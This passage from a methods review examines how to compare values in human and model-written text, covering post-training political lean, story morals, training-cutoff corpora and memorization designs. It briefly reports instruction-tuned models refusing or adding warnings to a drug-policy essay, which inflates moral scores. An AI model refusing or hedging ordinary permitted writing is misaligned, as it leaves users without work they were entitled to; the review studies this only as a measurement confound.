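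A neutral generator can easily appear to lean politically when its articles are compared with human ones. Suppose 60 of 100 human articles score +0.4 (right) and the other 40 score −0.4 (left), for an average of +0.08. A generator that writes every article at exactly zero moves the right-wing articles to the left and the left-wing articles to the right, but the average difference is −0.08, which looks like a shift to the left. A researcher can detect this by calculating the shift separately for left-wing and right-wing originals.

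Caution can change a text's moral score without changing the position the text takes. An instruction-tuned model may add a warning to an essay on drug policy, or refuse to write it and explain that the content could cause harm. If the scoring dictionary lists "harm" and "safe" under care, the score for moral concern would rise, even for a refusal. Stock phrases can have a similar effect. The phrase "a testament to the" is common in AI Brown's instruction-tuned output and absent from its human corpus, and it often introduces praise for someone's courage or a community's strength. A story that ends with its hero learning the importance of honesty also expresses a value more openly than one with the same plot and no stated lesson.

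### A political lean that base models lack

Trhlik and Stenetorp's study of news articles provides evidence of a political effect because it included both base and instruction-tuned models. Its nine models wrote 56,700 articles from summaries of 2,100 human-written articles. The 18,900 written from the neutral prompt are the best guide to what a model writes when it isn't asked for a slant.

Political shift is the generated article's score minus the human article's. By this measure, the instruction-tuned models had a consistent lean that the base models didn't share.

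If both versions of a model write from the same summaries, the score of the human articles cancels out when a researcher subtracts one shift from the other:

(M − R) − (B − R) = M − B

Suppose, for illustration, that the average shift is −0.12 for the tuned version and −0.02 for the base version. The difference, −0.10, would be the same whatever the human articles scored. It isolates the effect of post-training only if both versions come from the same model family, since different families also differ in size and training data. The classifiers must also treat both versions' prose alike, which is doubtful because instruction-tuned models write in a denser, more noun-heavy style.

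Base models show no consistent lean, but their individual articles may still lean left or right. A base model may write one article like a tabloid and the next like a news agency, depending on what the summary resembles, so its left-wing and right-wing articles could cancel out in the average. Post-training gives a model a more uniform voice, so even a small lean will recur from article to article. If this explanation is right, post-training may have selected one of the many political voices the base model had already learned, without teaching it anything new about politics.

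In later work, *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) also found a political lean in model-written news, and concluded that language models can introduce unintended political bias when they generate text. Finished articles alone are not enough to determine which stage of training produced the lean, so the comparison with base models remains important.

### Whether exposure or age could explain the lean

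The human articles came from NEWSROOM, a public collection of 1.3 million news articles and their summaries from 38 publications, dated 1998 to 2017. The newest were about seven years old when Trhlik and Stenetorp published their study in 2024. The articles were online long before developers collected the training data for the models of 2024, so the models may have trained on many of them.

The base models' lean could look too small if the models saw the human articles during pre-training. Base and tuned versions of a model share the same pre-training data, but the base version is more likely to reproduce it. For example, Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning almost eliminated near-verbatim copying by Llama 3 70B. If the base models copied some of the human articles, their scores would have been closer to the human scores.

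The earlier formula for a shrunken gap, g(1 − mc), can be used to estimate how much memorization this explanation requires. Suppose the base model's true shift is −0.12, the same as the tuned model's, and memorization has reduced it to −0.02. Then 1 − mc = 0.02/0.12, so mc is about 0.83. Even if memorization removed the whole shift in every affected pair (c = 1), the base model would need to have memorized about 83% of the articles. GPT-Neo's largest model completed only 7% of evenly sampled training passages, even with long prompts, and a news summary is a much weaker cue. If the true shift is similar across articles, memorization could therefore explain part of such a difference but hardly all of it.

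The age of the articles is a more serious problem for the raw shift. American support for same-sex marriage roughly doubled between 2004 and 2021, so a model that reflected opinion in 2021 would probably write about it more favourably than a newspaper did in 2004. If base and tuned models both wrote from the standpoint of their training data, this would affect them alike, and the difference between them would still be a good estimate of the effect of post-training.

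However, the two versions may react differently to signs of an article's date. If a summary mentions President Bush's proposal to ban same-sex marriage, a base model may continue in the style of 2004 reporting, while a tuned model writes in its usual present-day voice. The base model would stay closer to the old article because it imitates the period, and subtracting one model's shift from the other's would count some value drift as an effect of post-training. If this happened often, the difference between base and tuned models should be larger for articles from 1998 than for those from 2017, at least on subjects where opinion has changed. NEWSROOM includes publication dates, so this can be tested.

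On most subjects, the age of the human articles is a weak explanation for a lean that appears only in tuned models. Many news stories are about local crime, company results or foreign elections, where American attitudes have changed little or hardly affect the article. Post-training is therefore the most likely main cause, though changes in attitudes over time probably also account for some of the tuned models' average shift from the human articles.

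### Following a model's stance through post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied when a lean appears during post-training, which a comparison of finished models can't show. They saved copies of models at regular intervals during training and measured the stances each copy took. They started from four base models: Meta's Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion.

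Each copy answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The researchers adapted the questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for language models. One example is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy answered every question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. The researchers measured drift as the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus the average at the start.

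The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The result depended heavily on the dataset. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Neutrality was statistically indistinguishable from its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15.

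The stances in the data explain much of this contrast. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is so neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. If so, a Meta model's neutrality on immigration came from how OpenAI had trained an earlier chatbot. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes in stance were side effects.

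The two Llama versions had the same pre-training data and the same training cutoff, but their stances on immigration moved in different directions. A researcher who matched the human corpus to the cutoff would compare both versions with the same human texts and find two different value gaps, so the date of the corpus can't explain why the gaps differ.

The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) with two popular datasets and concluded that this stage changes stances little or not at all. They attribute this to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in length, tone or style but seldom in the position they take.

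Some of their figures are larger than that conclusion suggests. With one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18 depending on the algorithm, and support on climate change rose by 0.01 to 0.27. The 0.18 rise is larger than the 0.15 that the smaller Llama model gained from Alpaca. Neutrality fell by 0.05 to 0.24 in all nine combinations of three topics and three algorithms. Preference optimization usually had less effect than fine-tuning on WildChat, but these changes are large enough to matter in a value comparison.

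When the two answers did take opposite positions, the effect depended on the algorithm. The researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and then rewarded the supporting answers. On immigration, the smaller Llama model drifted towards support by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but did not drift with PPO. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point, and its effect grew when the researchers weakened that penalty. A developer can therefore change a model's stance at this stage with suitable data and a suitable algorithm.

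These experiments used small models and public datasets, and large companies rarely publish their training pipelines. Bhatia and colleagues cite some evidence that the pattern extends further, a 2026 blog post in which Engels and others also trace the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning. It is less clear that the results apply to essays and news, because summarising a news story usually doesn't invite the model to take a side, as a direct question about immigration does. The experiments also start from the base model, so they estimate M − B for short answers and do not measure B − H.

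### Story morals that almost always express a value

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found a large difference in how openly people and models express values. The study used plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, in 14 languages. For each summary in each language, three people wrote what they took to be the moral, 588 in total. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 196 each. Each model then marked all the morals for Schwartz's ten values.

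When GPT-4o scored the morals, 35.9% of the human ones and 2.6% of the model-written ones contained none of the ten values. When Gemini scored them, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. (The 0.1% can't be an exact share of 392 morals, since a single moral would be 0.3%, but it's clearly close to zero.) With both scorers, a larger share of human morals than model-written ones contained none of the values, but the gap was about seven times as large with GPT-4o (33 percentage points) as with Gemini (less than 5).

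The morals for a Dutch detective novel illustrate the difference. A Japanese participant wrote, "Even experienced detectives can make mistakes." GPT-4o's moral for a Korean reader began "Justice ultimately prevails", and 12 of its 14 morals for that novel mentioned justice. The next table shows the percentage of morals that each scorer marked for six of the ten values.

| Value | People (GPT-4o scoring) | GPT-4o (GPT-4o scoring) | Gemini (GPT-4o scoring) | People (Gemini scoring) | GPT-4o (Gemini scoring) | Gemini (Gemini scoring) |
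|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 | 33.2 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Universalism | 13.9 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 39.8 | 36.2 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Power | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Both models expressed the four most common values more often than people did, and power less often. The study also describes achievement as under-represented in model-written morals, but in its figures the models' share was higher than the human share in three of the four comparisons.

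Neither exposure to the human morals nor their age can explain much of the difference. People wrote the human morals for this study, so GPT-4o and Gemini almost certainly hadn't trained on them, and both sets of morals were written at about the same time.

The study can't show whether post-training caused the models' habit of drawing an explicit and agreeable lesson, because it lists seven models and no base versions of them. A base model might have produced just as few morals that express no value. Fables, school guides and reviews often state a story's lesson in terms of honesty, courage or justice, and a model trained on them may write the most typical lesson. A participant paid for a short task has no such reason to choose a typical answer and may just write that fate takes strange turns.

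The procedure could also have caused some of the difference. The models were prompted to write a moral that reflected values "important and widely accepted" in the reader's culture, while people in the survey were asked only for the story's central lesson or message. A model that follows its instructions will therefore name a value, and will tend to choose a popular one such as security over a contested one such as power.

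The way the researchers processed the human answers probably widened the gap further. They replaced about 12% of the human morals for closely resembling AI output, which may have removed some genuine answers that stated a value in a model-like way. Adding these answers back didn't change the study's results on similarity in meaning, but the researchers don't report the same check for the value marks. They also told GPT-4o to correct the grammar of the morals and keep only the first sentence of each, so any value that a participant mentioned in a later sentence would have been lost. This step would have affected the models less because they had been told to write a single sentence.

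In the study, readers in the same 14 language groups consistently chose GPT-4o's morals over human ones, which makes it more plausible that post-training plays a role. If developers' raters have similar tastes, preference optimization would reward this kind of moral. This could happen even if the answers being compared took the same side on every issue, because raters may see an explicit lesson as better style, while a value classifier counts it as a value.

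A comparison with a base model would help decide between these explanations. If 30% of the base model's morals lacked a value but only 3% of the tuned version's did, post-training would be the likely cause. If the figure were 3% for both, the cause would more likely be pre-training or the task itself. This test is feasible for at least one of the study's models, Qwen 3 8B, since Bhatia and colleagues used its base version. But a base model may not follow the same instructions, so the prompt would need to work for both.

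### When post-training is a confound

Whether a researcher should remove the effect of post-training depends on the claim the study makes. Suppose a newspaper editor wants to know whether an assistant would tilt the paper's coverage of immigration. Readers will see the output of the finished model, with whatever lean and caution its developer added. If the researcher subtracted the effect of post-training (M − B), the result would describe a model the newspaper won't use.

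A social scientist might instead use a model as a summary of the human writing it learned from, to study the values that writing expresses. M − B is then a confound. If GPT-4o's morals mention justice more often than people's do, this might be because justice is prominent in human writing about stories, or because raters liked such answers. Only the first explanation would be evidence about human writing in general.

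Post-training also confounds tests of the claim that a model comes to share human values simply by learning to predict human text. A finished model may score close to the average for people of its period because post-training closed a gap that remained after pre-training, whether or not the developer intended this. For example, if the base model scores 0.15 below that average and post-training raises its score by 0.15, the observed gap is zero.

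Post-training is also a human influence, but the raters and the staff who write the rules are choosing how an assistant should answer, which can differ from what they would write under their own names. A rater who strongly opposes immigration may still prefer a balanced answer from a chatbot. Agreement with the raters' choices is therefore poor evidence of agreement with their values, and even poorer evidence of agreement with the public's.

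Using a base model doesn't fully solve the social scientist's problem. Its stance depends on the voice that the prompt suggests, so a few prompts may misrepresent what it learned. Its pre-training data may also include text by earlier chatbots, which people have posted online in large amounts since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A base model trained on such text could pick up the neutrality of an older assistant, much as the Llama model did from WildChat, and M − B would then understate the influence of post-training norms. Among AI Brown's base models, this is a much smaller concern for davinci-002, which has a stated cutoff in 2021, than for Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data run to December 2023.

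## Using human texts written after the training cutoff

Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shows what post-training changed, but not whether the model trained on the human texts. The most common way to rule out that it did is to use human texts that appeared after the model's training ended.

### News that is newer than the models

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compares the output of six base models with 13,371 *New York Times* articles. The articles date from October 1, 2023 to January 24, 2024, after the release of all six models. The models were four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Falcon and Mistral. Each model received an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, then wrote up to 200 tokens. The paper compares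 this text with the real opening paragraph.

None of the six models could have trained on these articles, because a downloaded model doesn't change after its release. The release date is a safer guide than a stated cutoff, which may be wrong or not account for post-training. It also works for a model like Mistral, whose developer hasn't disclosed the training data. And it rules out training on paraphrases and translations of the articles, which an exact search of the training data would miss. The main exception is older material inside a new article, such as a famous quotation.

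Commercial chatbots need more care, because developers update them and those with web access can look up the article. The researcher therefore needs a fixed, dated version with web search turned off.

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues reused the dataset for a detailed study of grammar, *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), partly because the models could not have been trained on the articles. This was still true in 2025 because they also reused the text generated by the original six models.

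A newer model could have seen the articles in Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' dataset during training. Llama 3.1's training data run to December 2023, so they could include articles from most of the period it covers, and today's leading models have later cutoffs. The dataset is also on Zenodo, a public research archive, where developers might collect it. Because a corpus is unseen only by particular models, researchers have to collect new texts for each generation. If they test each model on different news, a difference between the models may reflect the news instead. They can avoid this by running the older models again on the newest articles, which none of the models has seen.

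### A new column by a familiar author

A text can be missing from a model's training data even when the data includes other work by its author. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, used 20 dilemmas published between May and August 2023 in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. Their version of GPT-4 had training data up to September 2021, and OpenAI had not modified it since March 2023. Raters who didn't know who had written the replies found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful on average. When people recruited online had to choose between the replies, they picked GPT-4's in 311 of 517 cases (60%).

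GPT-4's training data did not include these dilemmas, but Terwiesch says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that it included many of the earlier columns and that GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the earlier columns were included, but it is likely because the newspaper is so widely read.

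The prompt further encouraged GPT-4 to imitate Appiah by including one of his full replies, with an instruction to write in a similar style. The reply was to someone whose parents planned to disinherit children who married outside their faith. Matching the style was sensible in a study of usefulness, since raters might otherwise have chosen replies for their style. But the reply also takes a moral position: "Whom we marry is properly up to us." A model that copied this position as well as the style would score closer to Appiah on a value such as self-direction. Using new dilemmas therefore ensures that the model hasn't seen the columns being compared, but it can still imitate Appiah from his other writing.

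Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared the newer GPT-4o with Appiah on 50 dilemmas. Their sample offers less protection against memorization, because GPT-4o may have trained on Appiah's answers to some of the dilemmas. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, say that GPT-4o's cutoff "at least partially overlaps" with the columns in that sample, but they don't say how many of the 50 this affects.

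The overlap is a bigger problem for some findings than others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. Recalling his replies should have brought its wording closer to his, so exposure probably doesn't explain the difference and may even have reduced it. If the study had found that the two used moral language equally often, exposure would be a plausible explanation.

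### Recent "human" texts that a model helped write

Newer reference texts are more likely to be partly model-written, because models have written or edited a growing share of what people publish. If such text ends up in the reference corpus, the generator's output will resemble it even if the generator never trained on it. The study then overstates how similar human and model writing are, just as it would if the generator had memorized the corpus.

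In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles published by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as partly or fully machine-written. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was also below average for several subjects that matter for values, including war (4.3%), crime (5.2%) and religion (5.3%).

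False positives explain very little of this. Pangram's developer reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, and an independent test found a false positive rate of 0.08%. The independent figure matters because some of the researchers work for the developer. They also ran 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022 through Pangram, which flagged five (0.10%).

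Low false positive rates don't show how much machine-written text the detector misses. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels in a test sample but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. Russell and colleagues think the two tools treat partly machine-written articles differently.

Opinion pages are a natural source for studies of values, but they can no longer be assumed to be human-written either. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the share of opinion articles that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the writers with flagged articles were occasional contributors, while veteran columnists had a rate below 0.5%. Russell and colleagues also found machine-written replies in advice columns, including *Dear Annie*, so a researcher who compared a model with such a column could be comparing it with another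 model. Bylines and notes to readers rarely reveal AI use, which only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed.

The share is much higher on the open web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Among English-language pages, the share was 32.8%. These estimates include many pages from before ChatGPT, so the share among newly written pages is probably higher.

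Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for false positives and misses, using error rates that vary with language, length and type of website. They used one of the detectors, Binoculars, only on pages with English text, because it caught only 15.1% of the machine-written text in a test on other languages. Some error seems to remain after the correction. The estimates for 2019 run from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site is, although hardly any web pages can have been machine-written by then. But the overall estimate rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, so most of the current 24% is probably real.

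Model-written text is also becoming more common in research papers and peer reviews, according to several studies that Russell and colleagues cite. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 6.1% for pages on .edu domains, which mainly belong to American universities. But those pages include course descriptions and press releases, and most papers appear on other sites, so this figure doesn't measure the share in journals.

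Detectors are better suited to estimating the share of model-written text in a corpus than to deciding who wrote a particular text. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026, when the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the question remains unresolved.

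### When 10% of the corpus is machine-written

Suppose a reference corpus contains 1,000 articles, and models wrote 100 of them. The generator's articles have an average similarity of 0.60 to the articles by people and 0.80 to the machine-written ones. The average for the whole corpus is:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.62

The machine-written articles have raised the measured similarity by 0.02. For value scores, suppose the generator scores 0.20 higher than the human writers, and the machine-written articles express exactly the same values as the generator. The observed gap is then:

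0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18

The gap shrinks by 10%, as it would if the generator had memorized a tenth of the corpus and reproduced its values completely. The table applies this calculation to the measured shares, again with a true gap of 0.20.

| Source of the reference texts | Share flagged or estimated as machine-written | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers with circulation above 100,000, summer 2025 | 1.7% | 0.197 |
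| *New York Times* opinion articles, summer 2025 | 2.9% | 0.194 |
| All newspapers in the audit, summer 2025 | 9.1% | 0.182 |
| English-only web pages, August 2026 | 32.8% | 0.134 |

The loss is negligible for a large newspaper but about a third for English web pages. It would be smaller if people had used models only to edit their drafts, and larger if the machine-written texts differed from human texts even more than the generator's output does.

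Removing flagged texts helps if the detector is accurate. Suppose it catches 80 of the 100 machine-written articles and wrongly flags one of the 900 human ones. Of the 919 articles left, 20 are machine-written (2.2%), and the observed gap rises back to 0.196. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would also discard 45 human articles, probably those that most resemble a model's writing. Losing them would make human and model writing look more different than they are.

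### Unfamiliar events and small samples

Reporters covering events after a model's training ended have information that the model lacks. The corpus that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used begins six days before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. A model given a headline about the war could draw only on what it had learned about earlier conflicts. An emotion classifier labelled 10.8% of the human paragraphs as fearful, compared with 8.3% to 9.3% for the models. For disgust, the figures were 9.4% for the human paragraphs and 7.2% to 8.3% for the models. The researchers suggest that Meta may have filtered toxic content out of LLaMA's training data. The reporters may also have been describing violence that the models had no information about, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

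The ethics column has the same problem. One of the 20 dilemmas is about using ChatGPT for administrative work at a college, but ChatGPT came out more than a year after GPT-4's training data ended. In a later experiment with the same dilemmas, Meincke and colleagues found that people generally became more willing to choose GPT-4's advice after reading it, but became less willing on this dilemma and three others. The researchers note that GPT-4's advice on these four was more abstract than Appiah's and that the dilemmas were less emotional. GPT-4's unfamiliarity with ChatGPT may be one reason its advice on that dilemma was abstract.

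A short period also limits the range of topics. Two of the 20 dilemmas are about Taylor Swift tickets, and none is about abortion. A researcher who needs essays on a particular moral question may have to wait a long time for enough to appear.

There can be too few texts to detect a realistic difference. Suppose the difference in value score varies between matched pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 20 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.4/√20 = 0.09, so a true gap of 0.10 could easily be missed. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 125 pairs. At 20 dilemmas every four months, collecting them would take just over two years, and by then the model might be obsolete. With 13,371 pairs of news texts, the standard error would be only 0.003, so sample size is much less of a problem.

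A large sample of texts can still come from too few writers. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 12 *New York Times* writers and found that they differed more from one another in grammar than from the models. If values vary between writers in a similar way, a model's difference from one columnist is weak evidence of how it differs from columnists in general.

### Paying people to write new texts

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by commissioning the human texts. They can choose the topics, give people and models the same information, and keep the texts offline so that later models can't train on them. In the study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, the journalists had written their opening paragraphs with the whole story in mind, while the models had only a headline and three words. The researchers would have preferred to have people write from the headline alone, which would have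 made the comparison fairer, but they decided that it would be "really costly".

Payments in Terwiesch and Meincke's study give a rough idea of what it would cost to commission new human texts. They offered online participants $15 to rate advice on ten dilemmas, and those who compared pairs of replies took a median of 29 minutes, or about $31 an hour. If writing a 300-word reply takes an hour, 1,000 replies would cost about $31,000 at that rate. They offered ethics experts $250 each for a session of 30 to 40 minutes. If each expert wrote one reply for the same fee, 1,000 replies would cost $250,000.

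Supervising writers costs more, but unsupervised writers may use a language model, as many Mechanical Turk workers were already doing in 2023. Researchers could have people write in a room without internet access, but this limits the sample to those who can travel there.

The writers who are easiest to recruit are often unrepresentative. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had a representative sample of 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and GPT-4. But *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to the study, points out that undergraduates wrote the human evaluations. The study also used only ten pairs of evaluations. Because young adults are more liberal on subjects such as same-sex marriage, a model that matched the average American could look conservative compared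 with student answers.

Researchers can recruit more widely. Dillion and colleagues also compared a model's moral explanations with those of ordinary people, whom Meincke and colleagues describe as a representative sample. Such a sample suits a claim about the public. A researcher making a claim about journalism would have to commission journalists, who might write differently for an experiment than under their own names in a newspaper.

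### Choosing between older and newer texts

For some early models, researchers can use human texts written after the training cutoff but before ChatGPT appeared. GPT-4's pre-training data end in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT's release. Texts from those months are too new for the pre-training data and almost certainly not machine-written, although post-training could still have included them. No such period exists for models with a cutoff after November 2022, so researchers have to choose between older texts that the model may have seen and newer ones that a model may have written. AI Brown uses older texts, from a 2021 corpus.

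Whether human texts from before or after the cutoff give the smaller error depends on the source. Suppose a model with a 2025 cutoff scores 0.20 higher than people of its own period, and value drift widens the gap to 0.24 for essays from 2021. If the model has memorized 10% of those essays, and memorization removes 80% of the gap in those pairs, the observed gap is 0.24 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.8) = 0.221. For articles from 2026, suppose drift since the model's period reduces the gap to 0.19. The observed gap is then 0.19 × 0.983 = 0.187 at a large newspaper with 1.7% machine-written text, and 0.19 × 0.672 = 0.128 on English web pages with 32.8% machine-written text.

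In this example, the new newspaper articles come closest to the true 0.20. The old essays are a little further off, and the recent web pages are much further off. On a subject where attitudes have barely changed, such as extramarital sex, the old essays would have almost no drift. If the model had also memorized few of them, they could be as good a choice as the new articles.

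## Study designs that separate exposure, period and post-training

No corpus eliminates both memorization and temporal mismatch for every model, but a researcher can often estimate how large each problem is by comparing several models or several sets of texts. The simplest design uses two models with different training cutoffs.

### Two models and two sets of texts

Suppose model A's training data end in 2023 and model B's end in 2025. Human articles from 2024 could be in B's training data but not in A's. Articles from 2026 can't be in either. A researcher has both models write a matching article for each human article, then measures the similarity within each pair and averages the results.

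| Human articles | A's similarity | B's similarity | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (between the cutoffs) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2026 (after both cutoffs) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

B writes more like the journalists in both years. Its advantage of 0.05 on the 2026 articles can't come from exposure, so it must have a more general cause, such as a more natural style. Subtracting that 0.05 from B's advantage of 0.10 on the 2024 articles leaves 0.05 as the estimated effect of exposure. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

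B's 0.07 drop in similarity, from 0.70 to 0.63, probably overstates the effect of exposure, because A's similarity also fell by 0.02 although A had trained on neither set. The 2026 articles were probably a little harder to match. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares a single model with itself across periods. GPT-4.1's success rate at predicting research topics was 1.6 percentage points higher for periods it might have trained on, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5. According to the paper, even this interval can't bound the effect of exposure, because the two sets of questions also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

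The method assumes that B's general advantage is the same in both years. If B would have had an advantage of 0.08 on the 2024 articles without training on them, exposure accounts for only 0.02. One check is to split the later articles in half by date. If B's advantage is 0.05 in both halves, the assumption is more plausible. If it falls from 0.07 to 0.03, B's advantage probably fades as the articles get further from its cutoff, and would have been larger than 0.05 in 2024 even without exposure.

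For value scores, the researcher should use the size of the gap in each pair instead of the average difference D. Subtracting A's D from B's cancels the human scores, which can remove most of the evidence of exposure. Suppose half of the human articles score +0.4 and half score −0.4. A's articles all score zero, while B has partly memorized the originals and its versions score +0.2 and −0.2 respectively. D is zero for both models, but the average gap from the human articles is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B.

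### Choosing comparable models and dates

Newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed, which makes it hard to find a good pair to compare. Xiao and Cheng (2026) ran into this problem with test questions in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. For nine of 11 benchmarks, none of the models in a set of 12 was old enough to be unexposed. In a larger set of 69, the only unexposed models were a few old, weak ones. The estimated effect of exposure on a set of maths problems changed sign depending on how they weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark for which the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. For essays, two versions of similar size from the same developer are therefore a better pair than an old small model and a new large one.

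Studies that use a model's cutoff date to separate exposed from unexposed documents also need a margin around that date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched OLMo 2's main training data for documents from the committee that sets American interest rates. The model's stated cutoff is December 2023, but the latest of these documents dates from November 2022. Counting the committee's 2023 documents as exposed would make the estimated effect of exposure too small.

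Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, applied difference-in-differences to models that score texts. The texts were 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Seven models scored the calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and integrity. Two of the models, DeepSeek and Qwen, had training cutoffs in mid-2024, so they could have trained on news about the earlier calls but not the later ones. The other five, whose cutoffs fell before or after 2024, served as the comparison group.

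DeepSeek's average distance from the consensus rose from 0.457 before its cutoff to 0.485 after it. Removing the monthly pattern that the models shared reduced this rise from 0.028 to 0.020, and Qwen showed no change. DeepSeek's rise was largest for subjective qualities such as corporate culture, which have no later outcome that a model could have memorized. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that cutoffs explain little of the disagreement between models. This is encouraging for value scoring too, although a scorer has less of a political reputation to recognize in an earnings call than in a newspaper column.

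### Knowledge of events

A difference-in-differences estimate includes the effect of everything B learned from the period between the cutoffs, not just the reference texts. If a 2024 article describes a strike, B may have trained on other reports of it and know how it ended. B's article can then resemble the human one more than A's does, even if B never trained on the human article. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models answered forecasting questions more accurately when the outcome became known before their cutoff, by 0.05 to 0.26 depending on the model. Those models probably knew many of the outcomes, which they could do without copying any article.

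Unpublished texts from the same period can separate the effect of exposure to the essays from that of knowledge of the period. Suppose model B's advantage over model A is 0.10 on published essays from 2024, 0.08 on unpublished essays that similar students wrote that year on the same questions, and 0.05 on essays from 2026. Exposure to the essays accounts for about 0.02, and knowledge of the period for about 0.03. A researcher without unpublished texts could give both models a list of the relevant facts, or choose subjects that depend little on the news.

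A model's training data may cover the events it writes about in a study. This is a source of error if the study is meant to predict how the model's coverage of next year's events will compare with journalists', because the training data won't include those events. It is part of the result if the study is about how people's favourite assistant writes about events that were in its training data.

### Training with and without a text

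The ideal comparison uses models whose training differs only in whether it included the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as:

mem(x) = average M(x) for models trained with x − average M(x) for models trained without x

M measures how well a model does on the text. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. They trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could use the same models to measure memorization for every document. Training two models for every text would have taken far too much computation, and chance differences between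 two training runs would have hidden the effect of one text.

A news report about a Texas student suspended for saying that homosexuality was wrong scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. A routine notice about new stock options scored only 0.04 because its template was common in the data. These scores come from models with about 112 million parameters that went through their data 60 times. Commercial models are far larger and usually go through their data far fewer times, so the scores don't apply to them.

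When Zhang and colleagues left out one copy of a widely reprinted article, other copies or near-copies often stayed in the data, so the measured effect was small even if the models had memorized the article. To measure the effect of exposure to an agency report, a researcher would have to leave out all its copies and near-copies together.

The same definition works for a value comparison if M is the similarity between the generated and human articles, or the size of the gap between their value scores. The researcher would need to train many models that can write an acceptable essay, which few universities could afford.

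Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid retraining by following one model through its training. They compare saved copies of the model from before and after it trained on a batch of texts:

effect = (change on the batch) − (change on texts held out of training)

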